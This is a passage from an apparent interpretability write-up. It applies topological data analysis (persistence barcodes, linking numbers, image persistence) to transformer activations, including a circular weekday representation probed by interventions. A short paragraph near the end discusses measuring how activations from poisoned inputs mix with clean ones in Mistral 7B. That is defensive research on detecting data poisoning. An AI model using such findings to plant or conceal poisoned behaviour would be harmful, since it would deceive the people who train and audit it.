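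Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues instead moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, and the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The later layers were least sensitive to small changes at seven places, one at each day. Part of this pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names, but a weaker version remained without them.

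The gaps between days on the circle did not appear to represent the time of day. Moving activations halfway from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long push along the single direction that separates "early" from "late", outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations from one of the days towards the centre of the circle, rather than into the gaps.

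They also examined 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. Even within the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while adjacent days were 0.90 times the radius apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters. A scatter of 0.65 would fill much of the hole in the circle, which supports the explanation for why raw activations are uninformative.

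A continuous circle and seven clusters arranged around a circle both produce a long bar in degree 1, but the endpoints of that bar and the bars in degree 0 can distinguish them. For a densely sampled circle of radius 1, the degree 1 bar runs from nearly 0 to 1.73. For seven tight, evenly spaced clusters on the same circle, it runs from 0.87 to 1.95, because the loop forms only when adjacent clusters join. The clusters also produce seven long bars in degree 0, six of which end at 0.87.

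A model's representations may contain a real circle that plays no role in its computation. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle to calculate its answer. Neither a barcode nor a probe can detect whether the model uses the circle, so both methods require interventions as well.

### Linking and image persistence in transformers

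As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published measurements of linking numbers or image persistence on the representations of a trained transformer. Ren and Lim built their folding attention layer by hand and did not measure linking in a language model.

Linking numbers are hard to use on language models for the same reasons as with the photographs. Activations from a layer of width 4,096 would have to be projected to fewer dimensions, which can create links that weren't in the original data, and skip connections would let later layers undo even a real link.

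Image persistence is more practical, because it can be computed in degrees 0 and 1 even in wide layers. One could, for example, use it to measure the mixup of clean inputs with poisoned ones. However, linear classifiers labelled every held-out activation correctly from layer 16 onward in Mistral 7B. If a hyperplane separates two classes, neither can surround the other or link with it, so an extrinsic measurement would add little in those layers.

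Mixup would be more useful for a property that a flexible probe can read from a layer but a linear probe cannot. Comparing the mixup of the two classes before and after shuffling their labels could help show whether the classes are intermingled or only curved.
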